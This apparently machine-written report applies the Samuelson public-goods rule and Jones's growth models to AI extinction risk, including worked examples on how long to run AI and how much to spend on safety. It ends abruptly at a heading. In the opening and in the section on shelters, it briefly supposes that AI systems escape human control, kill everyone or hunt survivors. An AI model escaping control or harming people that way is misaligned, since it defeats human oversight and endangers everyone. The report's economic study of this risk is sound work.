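# The Samuelson rule applied to AI catastrophe risk as a public bad

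## Public goods, public bads and a risk that everyone shares

The Samuelson rule is a condition in public economics for the efficient amount of anything that a whole group shares, such as national defence or clean air. The group should keep buying more until the next small addition costs as much as all the members together would give up to have it. The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the rule its modern form in 1954. It also applies to shared harms. A group that grows richer by running a common danger should accept more of that danger only as long as the extra output covers the total compensation that everyone exposed would require.

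Advanced artificial intelligence may be such a danger. Some researchers believe that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone; others think this very unlikely. The rule cannot settle that dispute. It can only be used to judge whether reducing the risk is worth the cost, given estimates of the probability of catastrophe and the cost of lowering that probability. Whether the rule applies to AI at all depends on what kind of harm an AI catastrophe would be.

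### Rivalry, excludability and the harm nobody can leave

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it. A good is excludable if someone can stop others from using it. A streetlight is not excludable, because even if Bob pays to install it, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. Rice is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A public good is neither, and national defence is the usual example. Some goods have only one of the two properties. Fish in the open sea are rival but open to everyone, while a film in a half-empty cinema is not rival but is excludable, because the cinema sells tickets.

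These properties depend partly on technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

When nobody can be excluded from a good, people cannot choose how much of it they receive. Citizens may want very different amounts of national defence, but they all get the same amount. The Encyclopedia.com entry *public good* lists this as a separate property, "impossibility of rejection", and gives the example of a pacifist, whom the army protects whether he likes it or not.

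A public bad is a harm that reaches everyone in a group at the same level and from which no one can be excluded. The lack of exclusion is a problem for the supplier of a public good, who cannot keep out people who have not paid, whereas for a public bad it is a problem for the victims, who cannot escape the harm even if they pay.

Let π be the common catastrophe risk, the probability that an AI catastrophe kills everyone. This risk is non-rival, because the birth of another million people would not lower it for anyone already alive. By contrast, a burglar who can rob only one house a night is a rival harm, since every other house on the street makes yours a little safer. The risk is also non-excludable, because no one can buy a smaller π for themselves alone. Money can pay for a better hospital or a house in a quieter country, but an event that kills everyone also kills the people in that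 country.

Car accidents work differently. A driver who worries about them can buy a safer car, drive less or take the train, and her neighbour can decide otherwise. Suppose a safer model costs $1,000 more and lowers the buyer's chance of dying on the road by 1 in 10,000 over the years she keeps it. Some people will take that offer and some will not, and the group need never agree on a single level of road safety. (Road safety has a public part as well, such as the design of junctions and the sobriety of other drivers. But there is a great deal each person can do alone.)

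Some policy work already treats protection from AI as a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, place it in the same class as a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war. They argue that in a market, a company bears the costs of its safety measures but cannot capture the benefits, which go to everyone. Lowering π is a public good in this sense, and π is the corresponding public bad. But they also include algorithmic bias and privacy in "AI safety", and these problems affect some people much more than others. The claim that everyone faces the same level of harm is exactly true only for extinction.

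It is much easier to exclude people from the rewards of AI than from the risk. Blomquist and colleagues report proposals to regard AI technology as a global public good, and note that export restrictions could split the world into "haves" and "have-nots". Subscriptions and company shares also exclude people. So only some members of a society may receive the output it gains by running the risk, while all of them bear π.

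### The quantities in the rule

An example with a smaller danger makes the remaining terms easier to learn. In this example, 1,000 people live in a valley below an old dam. If the dam bursts, it will kill them all, so they share one risk.

Each resident would give up $100 of consumption to lower the chance of a burst by 1 in 100,000. The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of consumption a person would exchange for a very small change in the common risk, divided by the size of that change. Here it is $100 divided by 1/100,000, or $10 million. This rate applies only to small changes in risk, so it doesn't mean that a resident would sell her life for $10 million.

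When the risk is of a person's own death, economists call this rate the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US government generally uses a VSL of about $10 million. A driver who is just willing to pay $1,000 for the safer car has the same VSL, since $1,000 divided by 1/10,000 is $10 million. Applying this figure to extinction assumes that people value reducing both kinds of risk equally, but a person may care more about a danger that would also kill her children and everyone she knows than about one that threatens only her.

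The cost side is the marginal rate of transformation (MRT), the output society must give up per unit of risk to lower the common risk by a very small amount. If reinforcing the dam costs $60,000 and cuts the chance of a burst by 1 in 100,000, the MRT is $6 billion.

No resident would pay for the work alone, since it would cost her $60,000 and she values it at $100. But all 1,000 of them get the benefit at once. Together they value it at $100,000, so the work is worth doing. Per unit of risk, the sum of everyone's MRS is $10 billion and the MRT is $6 billion. Further reinforcement will presumably cost more for each step of added safety, and the village should stop when the MRT has climbed to meet the sum. That is the Samuelson rule:

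*the sum of everyone's MRS = the MRT.*

A situation is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The village with the weak dam does not meet this standard, because if each resident paid $60 for the work, each would be $40 better off by her own reckoning.

People rarely all value an improvement equally. Suppose that 500 of the residents value it at $100 and the other 500, who are less worried about the risk, value it at only $40. The total is now $70,000, still more than the cost, but a flat charge of $60 leaves half the village $20 worse off. A lump-sum transfer, meaning a payment between people that does not depend on anything they do, can fix this. If each of the more worried residents gives $25 to one of the less worried, the first group pays $85 each in all and the second pays $35, so everyone gains. The transfer must not depend on what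 people do because a subsidy tied to hours worked, for example, would change how much they worked and waste part of the gain.

### Why the valuations are added

Markets for private goods need no such sum, because all buyers face one price and choose different quantities. If bread costs $4 a loaf, Ann may buy three loaves and Bob one, each stopping when another loaf is worth less to them than $4. They therefore value bread equally at the margin, and total demand is the sum of their quantities, four loaves.

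With a public good, the roles of price and quantity switch. Ann and Bob get the same quantity but value it differently, so an economist has to add their valuations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. Neither would build it alone, but their combined valuation of 200 exceeds the cost.

In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter hosted on Econlib, the American economist James Buchanan shows that the rule for private goods is a special case of the rule for public goods. He imagines a community that decides collectively about a good named "your bread". Everyone else values your bread at zero. Adding those zeros to your own valuation changes nothing, so the condition reduces to the ordinary market rule, by which you buy bread until another loaf is worth no more to you than it costs to make.

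### Where the rule came from

In his 1955 paper *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. The two Scandinavians who matter most here are the Swedish economists Knut Wicksell, who published a study of just taxation in 1896, and Erik Lindahl, who published another in 1919. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, their school regarded taxes as voluntary payments that citizens make in exchange for public services, each according to the value he puts on them. The idea of a separate price for each person comes from Lindahl's version. In 1943 the American Howard Bowen published an article on voting as a way of allocating resources.

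Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954) divides all goods into private consumption goods and "collective consumption goods", of which one person's use causes "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". This property is non-rivalry. Desmarais-Tremblay argues that the textbook definition, which adds non-excludability, owes more to Richard Musgrave, who first combined the two criteria in 1969. The adding of valuations was also only partly Samuelson's discovery. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson's contribution was to put it in a complete model that also had a place for ethical judgements about who should have how much.

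Economists objected almost at once. Stephen Enke complained in 1955 that most of what governments provide does not fit the definition, since a highway or a public hospital serves him better when other people stay away. Samuelson conceded that his model was a polar case and that most real government activity was a blend of the two poles. Pickhardt (2006), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, finds that economists conventionally treat Samuelson's paper as the foundation of the field but still disagree widely about what a government can learn from the theory about its spending. Enke's complaint has much less force against extinction risk, because a probability of everyone dying does not get crowded as a highway does. Extinction risk is closer to Samuelson's polar case than nearly anything in an actual government budget.

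### What the rule leaves open

The rule is a condition for efficiency. If the sum of the MRS is above the MRT, society could lower the risk and, with suitable transfers, leave everyone better off. If the sum is below the MRT, society is giving up too much for safety and could gain by accepting a little more risk.

Who should pay is a separate question. In the village with mixed opinions, a transfer of $25 leaves the worried residents $15 ahead and the others $5 ahead. A transfer of $35 would swap those gains, and the reinforced dam would be efficient either way. Samuelson left this choice to a "social welfare function", a ranking of possible states of the world by ethical preferences. He thought that supplying one was not part of an economist's scientific work. But efficiency and distribution cannot be fully separated, because a person's MRS depends on her wealth. Hammond quotes Samuelson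 insisting that each person has a different schedule of valuations at each distribution of welfare. There are therefore many efficient levels of risk, one for each way of dividing the output, and anyone who calculates the level from today's incomes is choosing one of them.

The rule also gives no way to find out anyone's MRS. Samuelson wrote of the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the optimum, which he attributed to people gaining by misstating how much they care. Nor does the fact that a good is public mean that the state should supply it. Buchanan warned against drawing that inference, and his *Which Goods Should Be Public* treats the choice between political and market supply as a question about institutions.

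### How equal is the exposure?

The argument for a single π holds without exception partly because π covers only catastrophes that kill everyone. AI could do enormous damage without killing everyone. For example, an engineered disease that killed a tenth of humanity would be more likely to kill people who live in crowded cities or lack good medical care.

Buchanan worked through a mild version of this problem using a fire station that serves a whole town but protects nearby residents better than distant ones. He measured the shared good by what the town produces, one fire station, and let the differences in protection show up in what each resident would pay for it. The same method works for partial catastrophes. Suppose a safety measure lowers the risk of death by 2 in a million for city dwellers and 1 in a million for villagers. With a VSL of $10 million for everybody, the measure is worth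 $20 to each city dweller and $10 to each villager. These values can be added up as before, but no single figure applies to the whole population. The town must also choose where to put the station as well as how big to make it, and Buchanan showed that efficiency then requires a further condition for the mix of protection across residents. In AI policy, the corresponding choice is which dangers to work on first.

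Shelters challenge the other half of the definition, that nobody can buy their way out of the risk. A bunker that saved its occupants in half of all AI catastrophes would halve their risk, and a bed in it would be a private good with a price. Strictly, π excludes any disaster with survivors. But the people who could afford beds would have less to gain from making AI safer for everyone else, which would be worrying if they were also deciding how fast to build it. How far a bunker would help depends on the catastrophe. It seems a plausible defence against a pandemic that burns out, but a poor one against an AI system that stays in control of the surface and has time to search for survivors.

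Even when everyone faces the same π, some people have more to lose than others. Take two people who would each give up consumption at a rate of $200,000 per year of life, one with ten years left and the other with fifty. For a cut of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of dying now, the older would pay $20 and the younger $100. The rule allows for unequal valuations, but this makes them harder to interpret. As Buchanan observed of the fire station, it is difficult to tell a difference in tastes from a difference in what people receive. An old person who would pay little for AI safety may fear death as much as anyone but have fewer years to lose.

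Timing widens the gap. If the danger is greatest thirty years from now, the person with ten years left will probably not live to face it, so the common risk is close to zero for her.

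## Deriving the efficient level of risk

The dam example assumed what each resident would pay for safety and what the repair would cost. For AI, both numbers need a source. Each person's valuation can come from a model of how she trades consumption against her chance of survival. In the simplest case, the cost of safety is the output that society gives up by holding the technology back.

### One person's price for risk

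Take one person, labelled i, who will consume cᵢ if no catastrophe happens. Her utility, uᵢ(cᵢ), is a number that measures how good that life is for her. If the catastrophe comes she dies, and the model sets the utility of death to zero. She survives with probability 1 − π, so her expected utility is

*(1 − π) × uᵢ(cᵢ).*

Setting the utility of death to zero only fixes the point from which utility is measured. *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* shows that subtracting the same number from the utility of living and the utility of dying leaves a person's ranking of every life-and-death gamble unchanged, because only the difference between the two matters. The substantive assumption is that u is positive once death is set to zero, which means that the person prefers living. An ordinary death would complicate this a little, because people care about what they leave to their children, so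 money has some worth to them even if they die. Extinction avoids this complication because nobody is left to inherit the money.

Now raise the common risk by a very small amount, dπ. She loses uᵢ × dπ of expected utility, since that much more of the probability falls on death. Suppose that she also receives a little extra consumption, dc. Each unit of it is worth her marginal utility, u′ᵢ, which is the utility of one more unit of consumption, but she enjoys it only if she survives. The extra consumption therefore adds (1 − π) × u′ᵢ × dc. She is exactly as well off as before when the gain equals the loss, and dividing dc by dπ then gives her marginal rate of substitution:

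*MRSᵢ = uᵢ / ((1 − π) u′ᵢ).*

This is her VSL. The numerator is the utility she stands to lose, and the denominator converts it into consumption. Wealth raises the VSL for two reasons: a richer person has a better life to lose, and she misses a given sum of money less. A higher π also raises it, because someone who is likely to die has less reason to keep her money and will pay more for a given improvement in her chances. This effect is small when the risk is small. The VSL is 11 percent higher at π = 10 percent than at zero, and twice as high at π = 50 percent.

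The formula above suits extinction risk better than ordinary dangers such as car accidents, for which it may need a correction. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* derives a more general version in which people can put their wealth into contracts that pay only survivors. It reduces to the formula above when no market for such contracts exists. Annuities work because survivors collect what customers who die leave behind. With a common catastrophe risk, either all customers survive or none do, so there is nothing to redistribute.

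### From one person to everyone

Let Y(π) be the total output of the surviving world, and suppose that it rises with π, the risk society accepts. The slope Y′(π) is the extra output per unit of added risk. It is also the output society must give up per unit of risk reduction, so it is the marginal rate of transformation (MRT).

Suppose that society takes a small step of extra risk, dπ. To be no worse off, each person needs extra consumption equal to her own VSL times dπ, and the total bill is the sum of all the VSLs times dπ. Output rises by Y′(π) × dπ. If output rises by more than the bill, society can compensate everybody and still have something left to share, so it was taking too little risk. If output rises by less, society should take a step back, since people would give up more for the added safety than the safety costs. Only when the two are equal is no such improvement available:

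*VSL₁ + VSL₂ + … + VSLₙ = Y′(π).*

Suppose two people have VSLs of $8 million and $12 million. To accept an additional 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they require $80 and $120 in compensation, or $200 in total. If taking that risk adds $260 of output, they can cover this compensation and have $60 left over. If it adds only $150, they should reverse it, because they could split the $150 loss into $60 and $90, and each would give up less than the added safety is worth to them.

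*Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, gives the same argument for two roommates choosing the size of their flat, and also derives the condition with Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for finding a maximum under a constraint. To apply this method to risk, we maximize one person's expected utility while holding everyone else's fixed and keeping total consumption equal to Y(π). Each person's utility gets a multiplier λᵢ, and output gets a multiplier μ. Choosing consumption optimally requires λᵢ(1 − π)u′ᵢ = μ for every person, and choosing the risk optimally requires that the sum of all the λᵢuᵢ equal μY′(π). Solving the first condition for λᵢ and substituting the result into the second eliminates all the multipliers and gives the Samuelson rule.

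The λᵢ, which depend on how well society has chosen to treat each person, drop out of the rule. The division of output still affects the efficient level of risk, because each person's VSL depends on their own consumption.

For AI, the best level of risk may be zero, in which case the equation need not hold. The sum of the VSLs can exceed Y′(π) at zero risk, and then society should not accept the first small increase. The equation is also a first-order condition, so it can hold at a minimum as well as a maximum. Confirming a maximum requires knowing how the two sides change as the risk grows.

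### Jones's model: how long to run the AI

Using the rule requires a figure for Y′(π), the extra output gained from a little more risk. Charles Jones derives one from a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at rate g and adds extinction risk at rate δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To simplify the arithmetic, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk occur at once, so the survivors consume the same amount every year forever.

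One more year of running adds about g × c to each person's yearly consumption. It also costs each person a probability δ of losing a life worth u/u′ in units of yearly consumption. Jones writes this value as a multiple of consumption, v(c) = u/(u′c), so the cost is δ × v(c) × c. With N identical people, both sides are N times as large. Society should therefore continue as long as δv(c) is below g, and stop when

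*v(c) = g/δ.*

Jones's condition is the Samuelson rule in another form. In his model, Y′(π) equals gNc/(δ(1 − π)), and the sum of the VSLs, per year of consumption, equals Nv(c)c/(1 − π). Setting the two equal and cancelling Nc/(1 − π) from both sides gives his condition.

Population size also cancels, unlike in the dam example. A dam costs the same to reinforce whether 1,000 people live below it or 10,000, so a larger village should buy more safety. In Jones's model, a larger population has more lives at stake but also more people whose consumption grows, so the efficient level of risk does not change.

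To estimate v, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who may live another 40 years, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Dividing that by average American consumption of around $40,000 a year gives a v of about 6. If AI brought growth of 10 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, g/δ would be 10, and society should run the AI until growth had raised v from 6 to 10.

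How long this takes depends on how v changes with consumption, which depends on the utility function. Jones uses utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, whose main parameter, γ, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value to her of another dollar to a half if γ = 1 (the logarithmic case), a quarter if γ = 2, and an eighth if γ = 3. For each γ, Jones chooses a constant that makes v equal 6 at today's average consumption.

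With log utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, if today's average counts as 1. Raising v to 10 requires a logarithm of 4, and so consumption of e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. Jones's results for 10 percent growth are these:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at the stop, 1% yearly risk | Years of running | Total extinction risk | Years of running, 2% yearly risk |
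|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, it is efficient to accept a 1-in-3 chance of human extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, Jones notes that American output per person has grown roughly 18-fold since 1870. With a risk aversion (γ) of 2, growth should stop once living standards have risen 57 percent, at a total risk of 4 percent. The results differ because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1, so further consumption soon adds little to the value of a life, all of which is still at risk.

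The results also depend heavily on the yearly risk, δ. At 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should not switch the AI on at all. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent. Just below it, at 1.5 percent, even log utility would allow fewer than seven years of running the AI. Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up", and nobody can currently measure the yearly risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2. The 1-in-3 figure should therefore not be read as advice, and Jones does not offer it as such. The more useful finding is that the results are so sensitive to γ and δ.

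Most estimates from individual behaviour put γ above 1, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later model of growth and extinction, uses such a value in its main calibration. It suggests values of 1 or below for cases where a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion decide for everyone. It also points out a weakness of this family of utility functions, which is that the same parameter describes how one person spreads her consumption over time and fixes how much extinction risk humanity will accept, though the two may have little to do with each other.

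With v set at 6 today, the stopping rule fails if γ is below 5/6. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, then falls as people grow richer, so an AI worth running this year is even more worth running next year. If v(c) ever equalled g/δ, that would be the worst time to stop. For γ between 5/6 and 1, v rises with consumption but stays below 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that limit is 10. With 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 1 percent, g/δ is also 10, so v would never reach it and society would never stop.

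Jones's model also has no growth once the AI is off, which exaggerates the case for leaving it on. An extension by Tom Houlden, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. People then have a better future to lose, and in one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. The change is much smaller where the AI brings very fast growth, because 2 percent a year then adds little to what people have.

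### When people differ

Jones points out that people will disagree about such gambles. The poor gain more from extra consumption and have more reason to take the risk, while the rich and the very risk-averse have less. He does not derive a stopping rule for a society that contains all of them. The rule below is an unpublished extension of his model, derived for this report.

Keep everything else in the model, including the assumption that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Another year of running gives person i extra consumption of g × cᵢ and costs her δ × vᵢ × cᵢ. Adding up over everyone, society should stop when

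*(v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₙcₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) = g/δ.*

The left side is an average of v, weighted by each person's consumption. The weights appear because v is measured as a multiple of a person's own consumption, whereas the Samuelson rule adds amounts of money.

In a hypothetical society of three people, Paula consumes half the American average, Miguel consumes the average, and Rita consumes three times the average. One unit of consumption is $40,000 a year. Each person has a risk aversion of 2, so v = 7c − 1. Growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, so we should compare the weighted average with 10.

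| | Paula | Miguel | Rita | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (c) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Value of a year of life (v) | 2.5 | 6 | 20 | 14.9 (weighted average) |
| Gain from another year of AI | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Cost of the added risk | 0.0125 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.6725 |
| Net | +0.0375 | +0.04 | −0.30 | −0.2225 |
| Net in dollars a year | +$1,500 | +$1,600 | −$12,000 | −$8,900 |

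The weighted average of 14.9 is well above 10, so the rule says stop, and in fact never start. Yet two of the three people gain from going on. (A simple average of the three values of v would be 9.5, just below 10, and would wrongly point the other way.)

The result depends on how much total output grows, not on who receives the growth. If the whole 0.45 went to Rita, who owns the AI company, her net loss would shrink to 0.15. Paula and Miguel would gain nothing but still bear their share of the risk, so Paula would lose 0.0125 and Miguel 0.06. The total would still be −0.2225, but all three would now want to stop, so the disagreement in this example comes from spreading the gains evenly.

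### Paying people to stop

With the gains evenly spread, stopping hurts Paula and Miguel unless somebody compensates them. Paula needs at least $1,500 a year and Miguel $1,600, a total of $3,100. Rita would pay up to $12,000 a year to avoid another year of AI. If she pays each of them $2,000 a year, Paula is $500 a year better off than with another year of AI, Miguel $400 and Rita $8,000.

These payments change the three consumption levels and therefore the values of v, but stopping is still right afterwards because the weighted average falls only to about 14.3. Continuing while compensating Rita is impossible, because she would need $12,000 a year to accept the added risk and the others together gain only $3,100.

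Considering only one further year may be too generous, because Paula and Miguel would want to continue for longer. Each person's ideal running time ends when her own v reaches 10, at a consumption of 1.57. Miguel gets there in 4.5 years and Paula in about 11.5. Rita is already past that point, so her ideal is zero. Miguel's 4.5 years would beat any other running time in a pairwise majority vote. To accept an immediate stop instead of 4.5 years, Paula would need about $6,200 a year and Miguel $3,600. Rita would pay up to about $42,000 a year, roughly a third of her consumption, so there is still ample room for a bargain.

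### What changes without payments

If no money can change hands, the condition for efficiency is much weaker. Bergstrom (2002), in *A Primitive Public Economy*, describes two roommates, Anne and Bruce, who care only about the temperature of their room and how often they play cribbage. They must share both, and they have nothing to trade. The efficient combinations form a line from Anne's favourite to Bruce's, because at any point on it, a change that helps one of them hurts the other.

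Fewer outcomes are Pareto efficient when people can pay each other. In *Public Goods and Externalities*, the flatmates Ann and Bob also have incomes, and the heating is free. Ann likes 25 degrees and Bob likes 20. At 21 degrees, Ann would pay 12 per extra degree at the margin and Bob would pay 2 to avoid it, so both would be better off if Ann paid Bob a small amount for a slightly warmer room. Their marginal valuations sum to zero at 23 degrees, which is the only Pareto efficient temperature when they can make payments. Without payments, every temperature from 20 to 25 is Pareto efficient.

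Without transfers between Paula, Miguel and Rita, every running time for their AI from zero to about 11.5 years is Pareto efficient, which corresponds to a total extinction risk from zero to about 11 percent. This is because shortening any running time in that range makes Paula worse off, and lengthening it makes Rita worse off. All three agree that the AI has run too long only when it runs for more than about 11.5 years. An adviser who may not propose payments can therefore rule out those longer times as inefficient, but cannot use efficiency to choose among the rest.

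The running time has no single efficient value even with payments, unlike the temperature in the flatmates' example. Ann and Bob are a special case because their feelings about temperature do not depend on income. When such feelings do depend on income, the efficient level varies with the distribution of income. In *Allocation and Distribution*, Bergstrom (2002) analyzes a household in which Claude cares more about the shared good than Dorothy does. The efficient amount of that good rises from half of the household's resources towards two thirds as Claude receives more of the private consumption.

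In the AI example, dividing the 4.5 units of consumption equally would give each person 1.5 and a v of 9.5. Because this is just below 10, under the rule it is now efficient to run the AI for slightly less than half a year. Any unequal division raises the weighted average and shortens the efficient time. Compensation therefore narrows the efficient range from 11.5 years to less than half a year. Within that range, the running time depends on how society divides its output, and the rule gives one time for each division.

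Economists often call a change efficient when the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test, and stopping the AI passes it in the example even if Rita pays nothing. But then Paula and Miguel lose, and they have reason to vote against it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models the opposite case, in which AI development is efficient by the same test but ordinary households cannot buy shares in the AI companies to profit from it. If these households are risk-averse enough, they veto the development, even though the veto permanently costs them a fraction of their consumption. When they can buy the shares, which insure them against losing out, they let efficient development go ahead, provided that the cost of a veto is small.

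Rita's bargain also needs to last. She pays yearly, and once the AI is off she might be tempted to stop, while Paula and Miguel could threaten to switch it on again whenever they wanted more money.

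## What the rule implies for spending on AI safety

Society can lower the risk by turning an AI off early, or by leaving it on and paying for safety research, testing and monitoring. People's VSLs again give the value of a small cut in the risk. The cost of that cut is much harder to find, because nobody has measured how much the risk falls as spending rises.

### What a small cut in the risk is worth

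An American with a VSL of $10 million would pay $1,000 to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. There are about 340 million Americans, so together they would pay $340 billion. A reduction of 1 in a million is worth $10 to each of them and $3.4 billion in total. A safety programme that achieves this reduction for less than $3.4 billion satisfies the rule.

People who disagree about the size of the risk should still pay almost the same amount for a given absolute reduction in it. Someone who puts π at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent should both pay about $340 billion to lower it by 0.01 percentage points. Their disagreement matters when a programme removes a proportion of the risk. Removing a tenth lowers π by 0.1 percentage points for the first person and 1 percentage point for the second, so the second should pay about ten times as much.

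The value of a statistical life (VSL) is uncertain. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Over that range, cutting each American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is worth between $240 billion and $560 billion to Americans together.

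Poorer countries have lower VSLs. The economist Judith Chevalier notes in her comment on Jones's work that European estimates are about half the American ones (Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*). European income per person is also about half the American level. At $5 million each, the European Union's 450 million people would pay about $225 billion for the same cut in risk. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so if VSLs were proportional to income everywhere, the world total would be about four times the American one, or $1.4 trillion.

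Proportionality is at one end of the evidence, however. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, gives a range of 0.5 to 1 for the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. In a country with a sixteenth of American income, an elasticity of 1 implies a VSL of $625,000 and an elasticity of 0.5 implies $2.5 million. The lower elasticity therefore makes the worldwide sum larger. (Whether a poor person's safety should count for less at all is an ethical question.)

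Shulman and Thornley use prices of this kind to test a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with the lowest VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 7 percent a year, they value that reduction in risk at $646 billion for Americans alone. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost. At the prices above, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 3 in a million.

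### Jones's model of safety spending

To find the efficient amount of spending, rather than test a given programme, we need to know how the risk falls as spending rises. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a formula for this relationship. He supposes that a dangerous AI will exist anyway and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. In his 2023 paper, he asked how long to run such an AI.

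There are N identical people, each with income y. Each spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x, for a period of T years. At the end of the period, everyone either dies or goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has utility V. A discount factor β makes that later utility count for slightly less. Written with the common risk as π, each person's expected utility is

*u(y − x) + (1 − π(Nx)) × βV.*

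The risk depends on total spending, Nx, because everybody's contributions buy the same safety. If each person spends one more dollar, total spending rises by N dollars. At the best level of x, the utility that each person loses by giving up the dollar equals the utility she gains from the lower risk:

*u′(c) = −N × π′(Nx) × βV.*

Dividing both sides by u′(c) and by −π′(Nx) gives

*N × βV / u′(c) = −1 / π′(Nx).*

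This is the Samuelson rule for N identical people. One person's MRS is βV/u′(c), so the left side is the sum of everyone's MRS, and the right side is the MRT. Someone who chose her own spending without regard for others would leave out the N and spend far too little. The MRS formula has no 1 − π, unlike the one for running an AI, because people pay for safety before the danger comes, whether or not they then survive.

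Jones's formula for the risk is

*π(Nx) = (1 − φ)π₀ + φπ₀e^(−αNx).*

With no spending, the risk is π₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, π₀ is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger comes after ten years, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, risk aversion is 2, and people place no value on future generations.

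### The three factors and the results

Jones rearranges the condition so that it gives s, the share of income spent on safety:

*s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.*

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more. The risk is the π that remains at the chosen level of spending. The value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption per person, or about 180 when that consumption is $56,000. AI-driven growth would make this ratio larger.

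Jones first multiplies together three values that he thinks are on the low side: an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180. The product is 1.8 percent. But effectiveness and risk both change as people spend more, so he also solves the model numerically. These are some of the results:

| Case | Efficient spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
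| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation of equal size counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

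Spending is highest when it is moderately effective at reducing risk. If it reduces risk only a little, people have less reason to spend, and if it reduces risk a lot, they need to spend less to remove most of the risk they can. The value at stake is three times as high in the last row because Jones assumes that each newborn life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Whether future people should be counted is a separate question.

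Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Efficient spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

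The 15.8 percent is the optimum for a single set of inputs, while the 8.1 percent is an average over millions of sets, a third of which give an optimum of zero. The paper's conclusion makes the two easy to confuse, because it describes the baseline inputs and then gives an optimum of "more than 8%".

Zero is the answer when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones reduces this to a simple test. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and let WTP be people's willingness to pay to remove all of that part, as a fraction of a year's GDP. Spending should be zero when

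*ξ × T × WTP < 1.*

In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and WTP is 0.6, so their product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

### A check on the 15.8 percent

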